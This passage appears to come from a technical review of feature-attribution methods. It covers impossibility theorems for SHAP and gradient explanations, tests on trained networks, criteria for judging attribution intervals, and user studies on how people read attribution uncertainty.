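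| Explanation | Class of functions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | fully uninformative |
| Gradient | limited gradient | fully uninformative |
| Gradient | limited gradient and curvature | informative |
| Gradient | all polynomials | fully uninformative |
| Gradient | polynomials with limited degree and coefficients | informative |
| SHAP | trees of any depth | fully uninformative |
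| SHAP | sums of one tree per feature, any depth | fully uninformative |
| SHAP | trees of limited depth | informative |

The second-to-last row is surprising because SHAP values work especially well for sums of separate functions, where they recover each feature's own contribution exactly, up to a constant. But a deep tree's output can change a short distance from x₀, so knowing the contribution at x₀ doesn't help predict the contribution at other values.

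Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP values can be uninformative for simple functions if two features are always equal, because changing a function's outputs where those features differ can change the SHAP values without affecting any real case.

The negative results still hold if the user receives explanations for any finite number of inputs, because a sufficiently flexible function can satisfy each explanation on a very small part of the input space.

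The definition is strict because it counts a function with a tiny dent around x₀ as possible even if no training procedure would ever produce it. Günther and colleagues leave a version that requires high probability instead of certainty to future work. The definition is also lenient in that a method can count as informative even if it restricts the outputs only very close to x₀, so they call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. It also ignores some information that a user might want. For example, the SHAP values of a deep tree, together with its prediction, reveal the tree's average output exactly, but this does not make them informative under the definition.

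### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, start from a more specific task. A user wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes by up to δ, for example whether a higher credit score would raise the chance of getting a loan. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- A method is complete if the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average output over the baseline.
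- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients. The user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that one is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is that

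specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

Two functions of one input can have the same SHAP value at a point where one is rising and the other is falling. With a baseline of 0, the function f(x) = x is rising at x = 1 and has a SHAP value of 1 there. A second function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily through 1 at x = 1, so its SHAP value there is also 1. Completeness ties the attribution to the output at the baseline, which may be unrelated to the model's behaviour near x. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution value.

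The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must include at least one training example whose value for the feature lies outside the range the user is asking about. The model class must be rich enough to combine the local behaviours in question with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and for them SHAP values do show whether the output rises or falls.

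Bilodeau and colleagues also find problems outside the worst case, in simple functions such as ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, for suitable baselines, the SHAP value and the derivative have different signs at least a quarter of the time. For instance, if the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the SHAP value is 0.36a − 1 and the derivative is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

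Such misreadings can affect real decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a cancer-trial study whose authors concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. A Shapley value of zero does not justify this conclusion by itself, as the function |2x − 1| shows.

Gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that gradients reliably detect whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes. Their proposition uses one size of change for all differentiable models, which can't work. However small that size is, some of those models curve sharply within it, so the size has to depend on the model. This agrees with Günther and colleagues' result that a gradient is informative only if the model's curvature is bounded.

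### Results for trained networks

These theorems cover models that training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They computed attributions for 20 test inputs and used them to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They checked these predictions by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range and running the network.

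SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The researchers suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simpler, which would make a local slope a better guide.

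A SHAP value compares an input with the whole population, while the questions in this experiment concerned small changes to one feature. The SHAP values were therefore not necessarily wrong, but the results show that values that describe that comparison well can be a poor guide to the effect of small changes.

### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output changes by 0.01 or more when a feature rises by up to 0.05, and knows that the output can't change faster than the feature. Three evaluations, at increases of about 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05, may be enough. If the output at all three points is the same as at the original input, it can't have changed by more than about 0.008 between them.

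The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random evaluations would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never wrongly flag a model whose output stays constant.

Direct testing also requires a limit on how fast the output can change, since otherwise the output could take any value between the tested points. The same limit does not exempt SHAP from the impossibility theorem, which still holds for piecewise linear models with limited slopes. For a small neural network, bound propagation can replace the sampling.

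### From an attribution interval to the output

A sound interval contains the exact attribution, so every function consistent with the exact attribution is also consistent with the interval. If the exact attribution is uninformative for a class of functions, an interval around it is also uninformative. Günther and colleagues make the same point about estimates.

If the class has a curvature limit, an interval for the gradient does restrict the output. Let the derivative at x₀ be g and suppose the curvature never exceeds β. The proof of the positive result for gradients uses an inequality which, for one feature and a step h, becomes

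f(x₀) + gh − βh²/2 ≤ f(x₀ + h) ≤ f(x₀) + gh + βh²/2.

The paper includes no numerical example, so this one uses invented numbers to show how much β matters. Here f(x₀) = 0.2, the derivative at x₀ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the feature increases by 0.1. The last column gives the distance over which the output is certain to stay above f(x₀).

| Curvature at most | Output at x₀ + 0.1 | Certain increase for steps below |
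|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 to 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.15 to 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 200 | −0.75 to 1.27 | 0.005 |

If the output is a probability, the last interval covers everything from 0 to 1, so it doesn't restrict the output for a step of this size. A more precise gradient would hardly help, because even if the derivative were known to be exactly 0.6, the interval would run from −0.74 to 1.26. The gradient is still informative by the formal definition, because it restricts the output for steps below 0.005.

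Users rarely know a limit on the curvature, but the explanation can include one. Günther and colleagues consider an explanation that reports the gradient, a radius, and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. Such an explanation is informative even for functions with no general limit on curvature.

The gradient intervals that Wicker and colleagues compute over a box of inputs have a similar effect. Suppose the output at x₀ is 0.2 and the derivative lies between 0.5 and 0.7 at every point from x₀ to x₀ + 0.1. The output at x₀ + 0.1 then lies between 0.25 and 0.27, with no assumption about curvature. This also works for ReLU networks, whose slope can jump. An interval for a whole neighbourhood can therefore be more useful than the exact gradient at one point.

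Guarantees about a region also make other kinds of explanation informative. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different prediction. Günther and colleagues prove that such an explanation is uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, because the prediction could change back a tiny distance away. But it is informative if it is provably the closest such input to the original, because every closer input must then have the original prediction.

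### Five criteria for an interval

These results add to the plain tests of width, sign and order. A reader can judge an interval by five criteria:

1. The interval is sound for the quantity the reader cares about, or researchers have checked its coverage against known values of that quantity.
2. It is narrower than the range known beforehand.
3. It settles the sign of the attribution or the order of two features, if necessary through a joint test such as dominance.
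4. Together with what the reader knows about the model, it restricts the outputs at other inputs.
5. It widens when the information behind it is reduced.

An interval can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The table applies the first four to intervals for four different models.

| Interval | Valid guarantee | Narrower than known range | Settles the sign | Restricts other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
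| [−1, 1] for a SHAP value of a yes-or-no classifier | yes | no | no | no |
| [0, 0] for the SHAP value of \|2x − 1\| at x = 1 | yes | yes | yes, it is zero | not near x = 1 |
| about −0.08 to −0.07 for the slope of sin(x) at 0, from a line fitted between −2π and 2π | only for the fitted line | yes | yes, but wrongly | no |
| [0.5, 0.7] for a derivative throughout a box | yes | yes | yes | yes |

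The SHAP value in the second row shows that the outputs at 0 and 1 are equal, which is useful for comparing those two inputs. But it doesn't restrict the outputs near 1, where a reader is more likely to apply it.

The fifth criterion requires comparing intervals before and after a change that removes information. For an interval that reflects limited training, one can randomise the network's weights or labels, as Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye did. For a sound bound over a box, one can enlarge the box, and for an unfinished computation, one can stop earlier. If the width does not change, as in Gnasso's simulations with correlated features, it does not measure the loss of information.

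Not every interval has to meet all five criteria. Zhang and Janson's lower bounds are for a feature's importance in the population, so they need not restrict any particular network's outputs. The fourth criterion matters when someone wants to predict what a model will do, such as a loan applicant deciding what to change.

### How people use attribution uncertainty

An interval that meets these criteria may still not improve anyone's decisions. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) tested this in *Show or Suppress?* for uncertainty from noisy feature measurements. Participants accepted or rejected wines with the help of a system that predicted a quality score from five chemical properties. Two of the measurements, alcohol and "vinegar taint", were uncertain.

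The researchers compared several displays. One showed ordinary attributions, computed with a version of LIME. Another added the uncertainty of each attribution as a plus-or-minus number, meant as a 90% interval. A third suppressed the uncertainty by shrinking the attributions of the noisy features and shifting weight to the others, which in one example reduced the attribution of alcohol from 2.5 to 1.3. A fourth combined suppression with plus-or-minus numbers.

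The main analysis covered 131 people recruited online, who each used two randomly assigned displays, with 15 wines per display. Showing the uncertainty raised the average time per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds. Compared with ordinary attributions, it did not significantly improve the number of correct decisions, and it did not raise people's trust, confidence or ratings of how helpful the system was. Suppressing the uncertainty raised the average number of correct decisions from 12.6 to about 13.9 out of 15 and increased trust and confidence, without significantly increasing the time taken.

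This result favours suppression partly because of how Wang and colleagues chose the wines. All the wines were close to the accept-or-reject threshold, and the system was on the correct side of it in every case. Anything that made people follow the system more closely would therefore tend to improve their decisions. The study could not test whether an interval helps people notice when they should not rely on an attribution, which is one of the main reasons for showing an interval.

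Interviews with 12 other participants suggest why the extra numbers did not help. A few became less certain of their own estimates when they saw the uncertainty of each attribution, although these numbers only broke down the prediction uncertainty already on the screen. Some looked only at the worst case and lowered their estimates, while one focused on the best case and raised his.

One participant used an interval to defend what she already believed. The attribution for vinegar taint was −0.1, with an uncertainty of 1.0. She thought it should be positive, so she added 1 to her estimate of the wine's score, although the interval allowed a negative value just as easily. Readers can more easily justify a prior belief this way when an interval includes both positive and negative values.

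When the display showed attribution uncertainty, people who were more comfortable with uncertainty gave scores that differed from the system's by 2.1 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for the others. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that people who dislike uncertainty trust a system less when it shows them more uncertainty. The analysis was exploratory and relied on a short questionnaire.

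Readers can also struggle with the way an interval is drawn. Violin plots show the whole distribution of an attribution, but in a pilot study many participants could not learn to read them well enough to pass a comprehension test. The researchers therefore switched to plus-or-minus numbers, which are easier to read but leave out the shape of the distribution.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence about ranges. The researchers asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. Participants received no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature. Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group with no explanation. That group also chose to rely on the model more often, but this effect disappeared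 when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

The differences between the three types of explanation were not statistically significant, although the paper describes ranges as clearly superior. None of the explanations made people better at predicting the model's output for new houses, which is closer to the kind of knowledge Günther and colleagues have in mind. Also, the ranges were for feature values, such as a house's floor area, so the study does not show how people would use intervals around attributions.

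Even experts can misread what an interval describes. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that plots how several features together affect one prediction and displays uncertainty. All the participants in its user study were experienced in machine learning and eventually understood the display, but the word "uncertainty" confused them at first, and one took it to mean the uncertainty of the model's prediction. A label that names the target quantity and the source of the width, such as "SHAP value of this network, range over 100 samples of background data", would make that mistake less likely.
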